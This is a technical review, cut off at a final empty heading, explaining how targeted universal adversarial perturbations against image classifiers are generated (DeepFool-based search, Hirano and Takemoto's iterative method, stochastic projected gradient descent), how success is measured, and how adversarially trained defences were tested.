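# Targeted universal adversarial perturbations against image classifiers: the main generation algorithms and how they differ

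## What a targeted universal perturbation is and how success is measured

A targeted universal adversarial perturbation is a single fixed pattern of small changes to pixel values that, when added to almost any image, makes an image classifier assign the image to a class the attacker chose beforehand. If the chosen class is "sea lion", for example, a successful attack adds the same pattern to photographs of a bus, a teapot and a spaniel, and the classifier labels all three "sea lion".

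Universal perturbations go back to Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), who showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that one faint pattern could change a network's prediction on most photographs, though they could not control the new prediction. Targeted versions came later. They matter for security because the attacker does the hard computation once and then only has to add the resulting pattern to each image. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) name face recognition, traffic-sign recognition and malware detection among the systems at risk.

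### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image and returns one number, called a logit, for each class. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most results in this field, has 1,000 classes, and many ImageNet networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 input values. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier predicts the first class.

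The cross-entropy loss L(f(x), t) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to class t for image x. In the three-class example, it is 0.41 for the leading class and 2.41 for the last. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower this loss for the correct class of each training image, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. To decide how to change it, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which contains one number per input value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all 150,528 numbers in one backward pass through the network.

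That pass uses the network's weights, so the attacker must have them, which is called the white-box setting. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network's architecture and parameters and also has a set of clean images.

### Targeted or not, universal or not

A non-targeted attack succeeds when the predicted class changes to any other class, while a targeted attack succeeds only when it changes to one particular class. In either case, the attacker can compute a separate pattern for each image or a single pattern for all of them, which gives four combinations.

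The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces an example in which a network classifies a panda as a gibbon. The attack is per-image because the perturbation was made for that one photograph, and non-targeted because the attacker did not choose the gibbon class. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes a per-image, targeted attack that steers each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so a dog might be classified as an airplane. It targets an unlikely class because ImageNet has so many similar classes that a non-targeted attack can succeed just by making the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

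Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a universal, non-targeted pattern for GoogLeNet, an image network from Google. It altered no pixel value by more than 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 and changed the prediction on 78.9% of ImageNet's validation images. Many of those images ended up in a few "dominant labels", which the attacker did not choose. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) shows universal, targeted patterns for the class "sea lion", in which a person can make out something like the animal.

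In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner call untargeted attacks strictly less powerful than targeted ones. They also note that some target classes are much easier to reach than others, which is true of universal attacks too. For per-image attacks, they therefore report separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. Work on universal perturbations usually reports an average over a few targets, which can hide large differences between them. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) use eight targets in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, as do Sun and colleagues.

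Weng and colleagues apply the word "universal" to neural networks that output a different pattern for each image, because the trained network stays the same. Under the strict definition, which requires a fixed pattern, these are per-image attacks, and their success rates measure performance on an easier task.

### The problem that all the algorithms share

Write d for the perturbation, t for the target class and ε for the budget. Every method in this family looks for a d that does well on the following problem, or on a close variant of it:

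minimise, over d, the average over images x of L(f(x + d), t), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The attacker wants as many images as possible to be classified as t, but this count is hard to optimise directly because it stays flat under small changes to d and then jumps, leaving no gradient to follow. Cross-entropy loss provides a gradient but doesn't track the count exactly. It keeps falling as an image already in class t moves deeper into it, and a few images with very high losses can outweigh many that are just short of the boundary.

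The bars in ‖d‖ stand for a norm, a measure of size. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary length of d as a vector. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used limits of 10 in L-infinity and 2,000 in L2. They reported average norms of about 250 and 50,000 for ImageNet images, so both limits are about 4% of the average image norm. The L2 limit rules out changing all 150,528 values by 10, which gives an L2 norm of about 3,880, but it allows about sixty values to change by the full 255 if the rest stay the same. Most later work uses the L-infinity limit of 10, which becomes 10/255 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A visible patch is limited by area instead.

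If an update takes d outside the budget, projection moves it back to the nearest permitted point. For L-infinity, this means clipping each entry, so under a bound of 10, a 13 becomes 10 and a −4 stays the same. For L2, it means shrinking the whole vector, so under a bound of 2,000, every entry of a pattern of length 2,500 is multiplied by 0.8. Implementations vary, and the training loop in Weng and colleagues' paper rescales the entire pattern by its norm even for L-infinity, which is cruder than clipping.

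### One gradient step, then many

The simplest way to use the gradient is a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes the gradient of the loss for the correct class, keeps only the sign of each entry, and adds ε times that sign to the image. Every value then moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. The targeted form, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, write out, swaps in the target class and reverses the direction:

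x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of L(f(x), t) with respect to x)

The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a non-targeted step as a kind of "undoing training", because it raises the loss that training had lowered. A targeted step resembles further training on a false example, the pair (x, t), except that it changes the pixels instead of the weights. Under an L-infinity budget, the step uses the sign of the gradient. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a variant for an L2 budget, which divides the gradient by its L2 norm instead.

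A single step follows the gradient at the starting image for the whole distance, but that gradient is often a poor guide farther from the image. Kurakin and colleagues compared one step with many on Inception v3, another Google network, with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale and the least likely class as the target. One step cut the share of images classified correctly from about 78% to 29.5%. Twenty steps of size 1, with a new gradient each time and clipping after each step, cut it to 0.7%. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show how many images were classified as the target.

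Small steps with projection are what the field now calls projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard per-image attack. For a targeted attack the update reads:

x ← Π( x − α · sign(gradient of L(f(x), t)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection onto the permitted region around the original image. Mądry and colleagues started from random points in this region, whereas Kurakin and colleagues had started from the clean image. Mądry's team restarted the non-targeted attack 100,000 times on each of several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. However, they attacked each image separately,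 and a universal perturbation has to work on thousands of images at once.

In the universal problem, the attacker updates d instead of x. Since the same d is added to every image, the gradient of the average loss is the average of the images' separate gradients. Those gradients can point in conflicting directions, which makes d harder to optimize.

### Why one pattern can work on many images

It is not obvious that a solution should exist at all. A linear classifier shows why it can. Suppose that the target's score minus one rival's score is

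margin(x) = w·x + b

where w holds one weight per input value and b is a constant. Add d, and the margin becomes w·x + b + w·d. The extra term w·d does not contain x, so whatever d does for one image it does for all of them. Under an L-infinity budget the best choice is d = ε · sign(w), which raises the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

As an invented example, suppose there are 150,528 input values between 0 and 1, an average absolute weight of 0.001 and a budget of 10/255. The margin rises by 150,528 × 0.001 × 10/255, or about 5.9, so the target outscores the rival on every image where the rival led by less than that. The rise is this large because a tiny change to each of the many inputs pushes the margin in the same direction. A pattern of the same size with random signs has almost no effect. If all the weights have the same magnitude, it typically changes the margin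 by about 0.015, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel.

Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument for adversarial examples in general and tested it on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. An attack with a budget of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For this model, the attack needs only one pattern, which it adds to images of one digit and subtracts from images of the other. With its sign fixed, the pattern is the simplest form of a targeted universal perturbation.

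A deep network with 1,000 classes is a harder case for two reasons. First, the target class must score higher than 999 others, each with its own w, and Goodfellow and colleagues remark that it is usually impossible to find one perturbation that lines up with every class's weights. Second, the network is not linear, so w changes from image to image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which a clean image and its fast-gradient-sign counterpart lay in different linear regions of the network, with more non-linearity along the attack direction than along a random one. The linear account is therefore an intuition and cannot be the full explanation.

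In a two-class linear model, the shortest changes that alter the prediction for each image all lie along a single line. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed these changes for many images in CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, and found that they were concentrated in relatively few dimensions. A random vector of L2 norm 2,000 changed the prediction on 10% of images. A random vector of the same length drawn from the subspace of the 100 most prominent shared directions changed it on nearly 38%, and the perturbation their algorithm computed changed it on 85%. So different images share directions in which the network is easily fooled. Because the experiment was non-targeted, it doesn't show how many of those directions lead to a class the attacker chooses.

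### Three measures of success

The targeted success rate is the share of perturbed images that the classifier puts in the target class, excluding images that already belong to that class. The fooling ratio is the share of images whose predicted class changes, which is the natural measure for non-targeted attacks. Adversarial accuracy is the share of perturbed images that the classifier still gets right.

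An invented tally shows how far apart they can be. Take 100 images, five of which really are sea lions, and suppose that the classifier gets all 100 right before the attack. The attacker adds a perturbation with "sea lion" as its target:

| Prediction after the perturbation | 95 other images | 5 sea lions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 14 | 5 |
| Wrongly "sea lion" | 19 | 0 |
| Some other wrong class | 62 | 0 |

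The perturbation changed the prediction on 81 images, a fooling ratio of 81%, and adversarial accuracy is 19%. But only 19 of the 95 eligible images were classified as the target class, a targeted success rate of 20%.

Weng and colleagues report both measures for targeted perturbations, and their results show the same gap. On ImageNet images, the best-performing loss gave an average targeted success rate of 78.09% and a fooling ratio of 91.08% on the three networks the perturbations were built for. When they tested the perturbations built for one of those networks, VGG-19, on three other networks, the fooling ratio was still 39.46%, but targeted success was 0.82%. A reader who saw only the fooling ratio would mistake this for a partial success.

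Adversarial accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on perturbed images, complements the success rate. In tests by Sun and colleagues, targeted perturbations against GoogLeNet had a success rate of 58.4% and reduced accuracy from 69% on clean images to 19.5%. The classifier therefore assigned roughly a fifth of the images to a wrong class other than the target.

Papers also define the targeted rate differently. Zhang and colleagues calculate it over all images, including those in the target class, which would give the invented perturbation a score of 24% instead of 20%. The difference is negligible on ImageNet, where each class is about a thousandth of the images. On a data set with ten equal classes, a perturbation that changed no predictions could score close to 10%.

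All of these measures should be computed on images that were not used to build the perturbation. The attacker can adjust 150,528 numbers and may have only a few hundred images, so the perturbation can overfit to those images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a perturbation for GoogLeNet from 10,000 images, and its fooling ratio was 80.8% on those images and 78.9% on the validation set. When they used only 500 images, the fooling ratio on the validation set dropped to somewhat over 30%.

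### What separates the algorithms

The algorithms all address this problem, but they differ in choices such as what the budget restricts and what the attacker optimises. The budget can limit either the size of the change at every pixel or the area in which the attacker may change pixels freely. Many methods adjust the pixel values of d directly, while others train the weights of a generator, a neural network whose output is the perturbation.

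An algorithm must also combine gradients that disagree. It can process one image at a time and add up the results, average over a mini-batch (a small random group of training images), or gather gradients from several mini-batches before each update.

Finally, the attacker chooses the data and the loss. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, divide methods into data-driven ones, which need images, and data-independent ones, which don't. An attacker who uses a data-driven method but lacks the classifier's training set can use proxy data. Cross-entropy is the default loss, but an attacker can also use the logits directly and increase the target class's logit relative to the highest other logit, which is closer to what the targeted success rate measures.

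## Building the perturbation one image at a time

The first algorithm for universal perturbations goes through a set of images one at a time and adds a small change to the perturbation whenever it fails on one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed it for non-targeted attacks. Other researchers later adapted it to target a chosen class by changing the step it takes at each image.

### The non-targeted original

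Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start from a blank pattern, d = 0. At each image x, the algorithm checks whether adding d changes the predicted class. If it does, the algorithm moves on. If it doesn't, the algorithm looks for the smallest extra push r that takes the image across a decision boundary, the border between the region of one class and the region of another:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to C(x + d + r) ≠ C(x)

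C(x) is the class that the classifier predicts for x. The algorithm adds r to d, projects the sum back into the budget and moves to the next image. After a full pass, it measures the fooling ratio on the whole set and starts another pass if the ratio is below a threshold the attacker set in advance.

To find r, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool, a per-image attack that three of them had published earlier. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the image. For each rival class, it divides the predicted class's lead in logits by the length of that lead's gradient, which gives the distance to the boundary with that rival. It then moves the image towards the nearest boundary and repeats the process until the predicted class changes.

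The attacker has no control over the resulting class because the algorithm pushes each image towards whichever class is nearest. Suppose that the logit of an image's predicted class exceeds that of "bus" by 6 and that of "teapot" by 4, and that the gradients of these differences have lengths 0.02 and 0.01. Dividing each difference by its gradient length gives distances of 300 and 400, so the algorithm pushes the image towards "bus", although "teapot" has the higher logit. The nearest class may be different for the next image.

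Even so, most images end up in the few dominant labels mentioned earlier. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with an arrow from each class to the class that most of its images moved to. The graph fell into separate clusters, and most arrows in a cluster led to a single label. They suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images. But an attacker can't count on another network having the same dominant labels. In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) ran a non-targeted version on skin lesion classifiers. VGG16 classified most perturbed images as "benign keratosis", but Inception V3 classified most of them as "actinic keratosis" or "dermatofibroma".

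The order of the images also affects the result, because the algorithm stops at the first pattern that is good enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images five times for GoogLeNet and got five different perturbations. The normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1, so they were nearly at right angles to each other.

### Aiming at one class

The most direct way to make the algorithm targeted is to replace the condition C(x + d + r) ≠ C(x) with C(x + d + r) = t. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Using Semantic Information* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) does this. For each image outside the target class, its method runs a full optimisation to find the smallest r that meets the new condition, then adds r to d. It also saves time by projecting only once every k images.

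Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, use a much cheaper step. The journal version (2020), which has the same title, gives the same algorithm and the same ImageNet results. In the notation used so far, with α for the length of a step, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Set d = 0.
2. Take the images in random order. If the classifier already puts x + d in the target class t, skip the image.
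3. Otherwise, compute g, the gradient of L(f(x + d), t) with respect to the pixels, and form one step s. Under an L-infinity budget, s = −α · sign(g). Under an L2 budget, s = −α · g/‖g‖₂.
4. If the classifier puts x + d + s in class t, replace d with the projection of d + s. If it doesn't, discard s and leave d as it was.
5. After the last image, calculate the share of all the images that the classifier now puts in class t. Stop if the share is 100% or if the number of passes has reached its limit. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

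Hirano and Takemoto call step 3 the fast gradient sign method, but all their reported experiments use the L2 form, which doesn't take the sign of the gradient. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto say they chose the method over DeepFool because it takes less computation and works for both targeted and non-targeted attacks.

### What the acceptance test does

Step 4 is an acceptance test that discards every gradient step that doesn't bring the image into the target class. A single gradient step isn't guaranteed to do so. Wang and colleagues don't need this test, because their optimisation continues until the image is in the target class.

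Because a step has length α, the test lets the algorithm learn only from images that are already within α of the target's region, a limit that Hirano and Takemoto do not discuss. At the start, when d is zero, those are the few images that the classifier almost puts in class t anyway. Their steps move d towards the target, which gradually brings other images within α of the region. If no image is close enough at the start, d stays at zero and every later pass repeats the same failed attempts, so the attacker has to choose α carefully. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, used a grid search, trying a range of values and keeping the one that worked best on the building images.

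The test also looks at only one image. An accepted step can push other images back out of the target class, and the algorithm won't notice until it visits them again. An invented example with a perturbation of just two values, d = (d₁, d₂), shows how this happens. Suppose that three images are in the target class under these conditions:

- image A when d₁ > 1.8
- image B when d₂ − d₁ > 0.5
- image C when d₂ − d₁ > 0.8

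At d = (1, 2), the perturbation moves B and C into the target class, but not A. The gradient for A points along d₁, and a step of length 1 gives d = (2, 2). The algorithm accepts this step because A is now in the target class, but B and C no longer are, so the number of successes falls from two to one.

Projection can also undo a success, because the algorithm tests the image before projecting. Once d is at the limit of an L2 budget, projection cancels any part of a step that would only make d longer. The pseudocode also returns the last perturbation, which may not be the best one it found.

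Wang and colleagues saw this kind of instability in their algorithm. They call it greedy because it handles each image as it comes, and they note that it isn't guaranteed to converge to the best solution. When they made the budget very small, the success rate fluctuated far below the level they wanted, and the fluctuations grew as the budget shrank. Projecting more often helped somewhat. With 3,000 images from CIFAR-10 and "frog" as the target, projecting every 100 images gave a success rate of 97.61% on held-out images, compared with 92.66% when they projected once per pass. Projecting once per pass took slightly more than half as long.

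None of the papers in this group tests Hirano and Takemoto's algorithm without its acceptance test, so we don't know how much the test contributes. It does waste information, because it discards rejected steps even if thousands of them point in roughly the same direction. A method that averages gradients over many images would use that information.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Hirano and Takemoto state their budgets as a percentage of the average L2 norm of an image. On CIFAR-10, they built perturbations from 10,000 training images, 1,000 per class, and tested them on the 10,000 test images. They attacked VGG-20 and ResNet-20, with each of the ten classes as the target. The success rate was above 80% at a budget of 5% and close to 100% at budgets above 10%.

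Like Zhang and colleagues, they include images that already belong to the target class when calculating the success rate. If the classifier still labels all of those correctly, a reported 80% on CIFAR-10 means the perturbation moved about 78% of the other images to the target class.

For ImageNet, they divided the 50,000 validation images into 40,000 for building and 10,000 for testing, and ran at most five passes. The three target classes were golf ball, broccoli and stone wall. The budgets were 3,000 and 4,000, or 6% and 8% of the average norm. The success rates on the test images were:

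| Target class and budget | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball, 6% | 57.6% | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| Golf ball, 8% | 80.6% | 80.1% | 89.8% |
| Broccoli, 6% | 29.0% | 30.5% | 46.6% |
| Broccoli, 8% | 59.5% | 59.4% | 73.9% |
| Stone wall, 6% | 46.7% | 48.1% | 74.4% |
| Stone wall, 8% | 74.5% | 72.9% | 91.3% |

Random patterns of the same size scored below 1% in every case.

Targeting clearly lowers the success rate, even with a larger perturbation budget. On VGG-16, the original non-targeted algorithm changed the prediction on 90.3% of validation images with an L2 budget of 2,000. The targeted version, with a budget of 3,000, produced the chosen class on 29.0% to 57.6% of test images. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the step at each image, but the gap is large.

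Success rates on the building images and the test images differed by at most 1.2 percentage points, which Hirano and Takemoto read as a sign that the perturbations did not overfit. The low scores are therefore not a failure to generalise. For broccoli on VGG-16 at 6%, the algorithm succeeded on only 29.3% of the building images, even after visiting each up to five times. A larger budget or a better search method would probably help more than extra images of the same kind.

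Hirano and Takemoto give two reasons why the rates are lower than on CIFAR-10, but they tested neither. A particular class is harder to hit among 1,000 than among ten. They also built the perturbations from validation images, and they suggest that the network's own training images might have worked better.

### How much the target matters

At 6% on ResNet-50, the success rate was 74.4% for stone wall and 46.6% for broccoli. The ranking also changes with the network. Golf ball was an easier target than stone wall on both VGG networks, but a harder one on ResNet-50. Three out of 1,000 classes are too few to show how widely success rates vary between targets.

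Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto found even larger differences in their medical study, which attacked seven network architectures that classify retinal scans into four classes. On VGG16, a perturbation that targeted choroidal neovascularisation, a disease of the blood vessels, had a success rate of 97.7%. A perturbation of the same size that targeted "normal" had a success rate of only 32.4%. A random pattern scored 25.4%, because a quarter of the scans were normal to begin with. If all of the normal scans stayed in their class, the "normal" perturbation worked on only about 10% of the diseased ones. On ResNet50, the success rate for the "normal" target was 84.9%.

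Minagi and colleagues then built the perturbations from ordinary photographs instead of medical images. Most of these attacks succeeded on more than 90% of medical test images. When melanoma was the target, the success rate was about 95% on two networks but about 10% on the third, no better than a random pattern. They don't explain the failure. Hardly any photographs may have come within one step of the melanoma region, so that the acceptance test rejected almost everything. Or the algorithm may have found a pattern that worked on the photographs but not on skin lesions.

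### Patterns that resemble the target

Hirano and Takemoto remark that their perturbations for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet seem to reflect the shape of the target object. They judged this by eye, from patterns whose contrast they had stretched for display. They found the ImageNet patterns almost imperceptible at their actual strength, except on whitish images.

Wang and colleagues tried to measure the resemblance. They ran a standard edge detector on 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class from CIFAR-10, then calculated the cosine similarity between these edge maps and their perturbations. For all ten classes, their targeted universal perturbations were more similar to the target's edges than perturbations from four other attacks were. However, they did not report how similar a "frog" perturbation is to the edges of cats or trucks, so the result doesn't establish that the patterns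 depict the target in particular. *Understanding Adversarial Examples From the Mutual Influence of Images* (2020) goes further, proposing that universal perturbations contain dominant features and that the images act like noise to them.

### Cost

Hirano and Takemoto presented their method as a simpler alternative to training a generator. In 2019, they expected it to need less computation and left the comparison for future work. In the 2020 version, they dropped that caveat and stated that generators need too much computation for large images such as ImageNet's, but they reported no measurements of computation for either method.

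Hayes and Danezis had already run a generator on ImageNet in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017), so the stronger claim is wrong as it stands. They reported that their generator beat the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in non-targeted attacks on ImageNet. Hirano and Takemoto took their three ImageNet target classes from that paper.

The image-by-image method may also require a lot of computation. Five passes over 40,000 images make 200,000 visits, and each visit to an image outside the target class requires a gradient and two separate predictions. The visits must happen in sequence because each one starts from the perturbation the last one left. Graphics processors are poorly suited to this because they get their speed from handling many images at once.

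## Stochastic projected gradient descent on batches of images

Stochastic projected gradient descent (sPGD) updates the perturbation using a whole batch of images at a time. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, and Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Training*, both arrived at it in 2018, and the papers came out at conferences in 2019 and 2020. Both groups were working on defences and needed universal perturbations that took little compute to generate, so that they could train and test classifiers against them.

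### The update rule

The method is the per-image PGD attack with the average loss over many images in place of the loss for one. Computing the gradient for every image before each step would be slow, so the attacker estimates it from a mini-batch. The non-targeted update is:

d ← Π( d + α · sign( mean over the batch of the gradient of L(f(x + d), y) ) )

Here y is the correct class of each image, and α and Π are the step size and projection, as before. Mummadi and colleagues get a targeted attack by replacing y with the target class t and reversing the direction of the step:

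d ← Π( d − α · sign( mean over the batch of the gradient of L(f(x + d), t) ) )

The attacker has to make both changes. Replacing the label alone would push images away from the target class, and reversing the step alone would make the classifier more confident in the correct class.

The targeted algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with d = 0 or with a random pattern inside the budget.
2. Draw a mini-batch of images.
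3. Add d to every image in the batch, compute the gradient of each image's loss for class t, and average the gradients.
4. Move each entry of d by α in the direction that lowers the average loss.
5. Project d back into the budget.
6. Return to step 2 with a new batch, until the number of steps reaches its limit.

Unlike Hirano and Takemoto's algorithm, sPGD has no acceptance test, so images far from the target region contribute to the average even if no single step could move them there. Batches also run efficiently on graphics processors.

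### A step worked by hand

Suppose that a batch contains two images, A and B, with three pixels each. The gradients of their target-class losses are:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Image B | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Mean | −0.25 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Step | +α | −α | +α |

Pixel 2 is the only pixel where the same change, lowering the value, reduces the loss for both images. At pixel 1, raising the value reduces A's loss but increases B's. A's gradient is larger, so the value goes up. The gradients also have opposite signs at pixel 3, but B's is larger there, so the value moves in the direction that reduces B's loss.

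To a first approximation, the step changes A's loss by (−0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1)α = −0.9α and B's by (0.3 − 0.4 − 0.5)α = −0.6α. Both images move towards the target class, but a step that followed only A's gradient would have lowered A's loss by 1.1α, and one that followed only B's would have lowered B's by 1.2α.

Projection then clips each pixel of d to the budget. Suppose α is 1, the budget is 10 and d is (10, 0, −3) before the step. The step gives (11, −1, −2), and clipping gives (10, −1, −2). Pixel 1 was already at its limit, so the step doesn't help A at the pixel where A's gradient was largest.

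### Why the non-targeted version caps the loss

The non-targeted attack maximises the cross-entropy loss for the correct class, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to that class. This loss has no upper limit. Shafahi and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, a perturbation could maximise the average loss by driving the loss of a single image to infinity while every other image kept its correct label. Mummadi and colleagues describe the same problem as images competing for a perturbation of limited size, with a "winner-takes-all tendency".

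This happens because the derivative of −log p with respect to the logit of the same class is p − 1. Its magnitude is 0.01 for an image that the classifier gets right with a probability of 0.99, and 0.99 for an image that the attack has already fooled, where the correct class has a probability of only 0.01. If the two images' logits are about equally sensitive to the pixels, the fooled image has about a hundred times as much influence on the next step as the image that is still classified correctly.

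Both groups therefore cap each image's loss at a fixed value. Above the cap, the gradient is zero, so the image contributes nothing to the average gradient. Mummadi and colleagues set the cap at −log 0.2, or about 1.61, which an image reaches when the probability of its correct class falls to 20%. Shafahi and colleagues use a much higher cap of 9, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.01%. In their non-targeted tests on Inception v3, with five random sets of training images, the attack was stronger with this cap than without one.

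This argument needs to be modified for targeted attacks, which minimise the loss for the target class t. This loss cannot fall below zero. The derivative still has a size of 1 − p, but p is now the probability of class t. The derivative is therefore close to zero for images where the attack already succeeds and close to one where it doesn't, so the successful images automatically contribute little to the gradient.

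Using the cap in the targeted version would harm the attack. With a cap of −log 0.2, any image with a target-class probability below 20% would contribute no gradient. At the start, that is nearly every image outside the target class, so the attack might never make progress. Hirano and Takemoto's acceptance test has much the same weakness. Mummadi and colleagues left the cap out of their targeted attacks.

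The targeted loss has its own imbalance, though. An image that the perturbation may never bring into the target class has about as much influence as one that is much closer to it, because the derivative is 0.9999 for an image with a target-class probability of 0.01% and 0.99 for one with a probability of 1%.

### Choosing the optimiser

The sign is only one way to turn an average gradient into a step. Shafahi and colleagues compared four in a non-targeted attack on a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10. They used 5,000 training images, batches of 128, a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale and a step size of 1. The network classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly. After each attack, its accuracy was:

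| Optimiser | How it forms the step | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | Uses the raw gradient | 42.56% |
| Momentum | Adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients | 13.08% |
| Adam | Rescales each entry by its recent size | 13.30% |
| PGD | Keeps only the sign | 13.79% |

The last three are too close to rank. Momentum, which doesn't take the sign of the gradient, did as well as PGD, so the sign is not essential to a strong attack. However, Shafahi and colleagues found that PGD and Adam converged faster and were less sensitive to the step size. They used the sign version in most of their other experiments. Plain gradient descent may have done badly mainly because a step size of 1 was too small, since raw gradients can be tiny compared with pixel values.

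They also note that stochastic gradient methods have convergence guarantees if the step size shrinks over time. But their ImageNet attacks used signed steps of a constant size, so the guarantees don't directly apply.

### Speed and strength compared with the older search

Shafahi and colleagues ran non-targeted attacks on ImageNet with sPGD and with the DeepFool-based algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Both algorithms made ten passes over the same 5,000 images, with a budget of 10.

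| | Inception V1 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy after the DeepFool-based attack | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy after sPGD | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Time for the DeepFool-based attack | 9,856 s | 6,076 s |
| Time for sPGD | 482 s | 953 s |

So sPGD was about 20 times as fast on one network and six times as fast on the other, and it reduced accuracy more. Shafahi and colleagues measured accuracy because the fooling ratio also counts images that the classifier got wrong without the perturbation and right with it.

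The comparison probably overstates sPGD's advantage somewhat. An accuracy as high as 40.7% is hard to reconcile with the 78.9% fooling ratio in the original paper, although that perturbation was made from twice as many images. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) later compared both methods using 10,000 images and found a smaller gap. With cross-entropy loss, sPGD perturbations had fooling ratios of 90.7% to 96.0% on the five networks they were built for, compared with 74.5% to 86.5% for the older method. These attacks were also non-targeted.

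The speed advantage over Hirano and Takemoto's targeted algorithm is likely smaller, because that algorithm's steps take less computation than DeepFool's. None of these papers timed it against stochastic projected gradient descent.

### Testing hardened classifiers

Mummadi and colleagues used sPGD mainly to measure how well a classifier resists universal perturbations after adversarial training, which trains it on perturbed images with their correct labels. Their own variant, shared adversarial training, splits each training batch into small groups and computes one perturbation per group, so the classifier learns to resist perturbations that have to work on several images.

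To score a classifier, they searched for the smallest L-infinity budget at which sPGD made it misclassify at least 75% of images. They tried ten budgets between 0 and 255, halving the remaining range each time. Within each attack, each step was 2.5% smaller than the one before, and the steps added up to four times the budget. With 200 steps, the first moves each pixel by about a tenth of the budget and the last by less than a thousandth of it, so the attack makes large changes early and only small adjustments later.

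Their classification results are all non-targeted. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed a budget of 14.9 against an ordinary network and 44.1 against one with shared adversarial training, which lowered accuracy on clean images from 93.25% to about 90%. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the same training raised the required budget from 8.4 to 25.6 and lowered accuracy from 77.57% to 72.74%. The perturbation for the undefended ImageNet network sent nearly all images to the same wrong class, although the attack had no target. The defended networks' errors were spread over many more classes.

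The targeted results come from a different task, semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. The data were street photographs from the Cityscapes collection, and the target was the segmentation of one particular street scene. The attack counted as successful if, on average, more than 95% of the pixels in the network's output matched that scene. These are the smallest budgets that the attacks found:

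| Attack | Undefended | Standard adversarial training | Shared adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 19.9 | 62.5 | 111.7 |
| Non-targeted | 8.5 | 25 | 47.8 |

The targeted attack needed more than twice the budget of the non-targeted attack to reach the chosen scene, however the network was trained. The perturbations that defeated the hardened network clearly showed patterns from the target scene. Mummadi and colleagues explain that a per-image attack can also erase features of the original image, such as the edge of a windowsill. A universal attack can't do this because the attacker doesn't know which images the perturbation will be added to, so it has to add stronger features of the target.

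All these budgets are upper limits on a classifier's true robustness. If sPGD fails at a budget of 40, a better algorithm might still succeed there, so testing with a weak attack overstates how robust a defence is. Mummadi and colleagues partly checked for this on CIFAR-10 by repeating the test with DeepFool-based perturbations, and adversarial training still outperformed the earlier defence they compared it with. The targeted experiment had no such check, and it covered a single target scene and 16 test images.

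### Conflicting images

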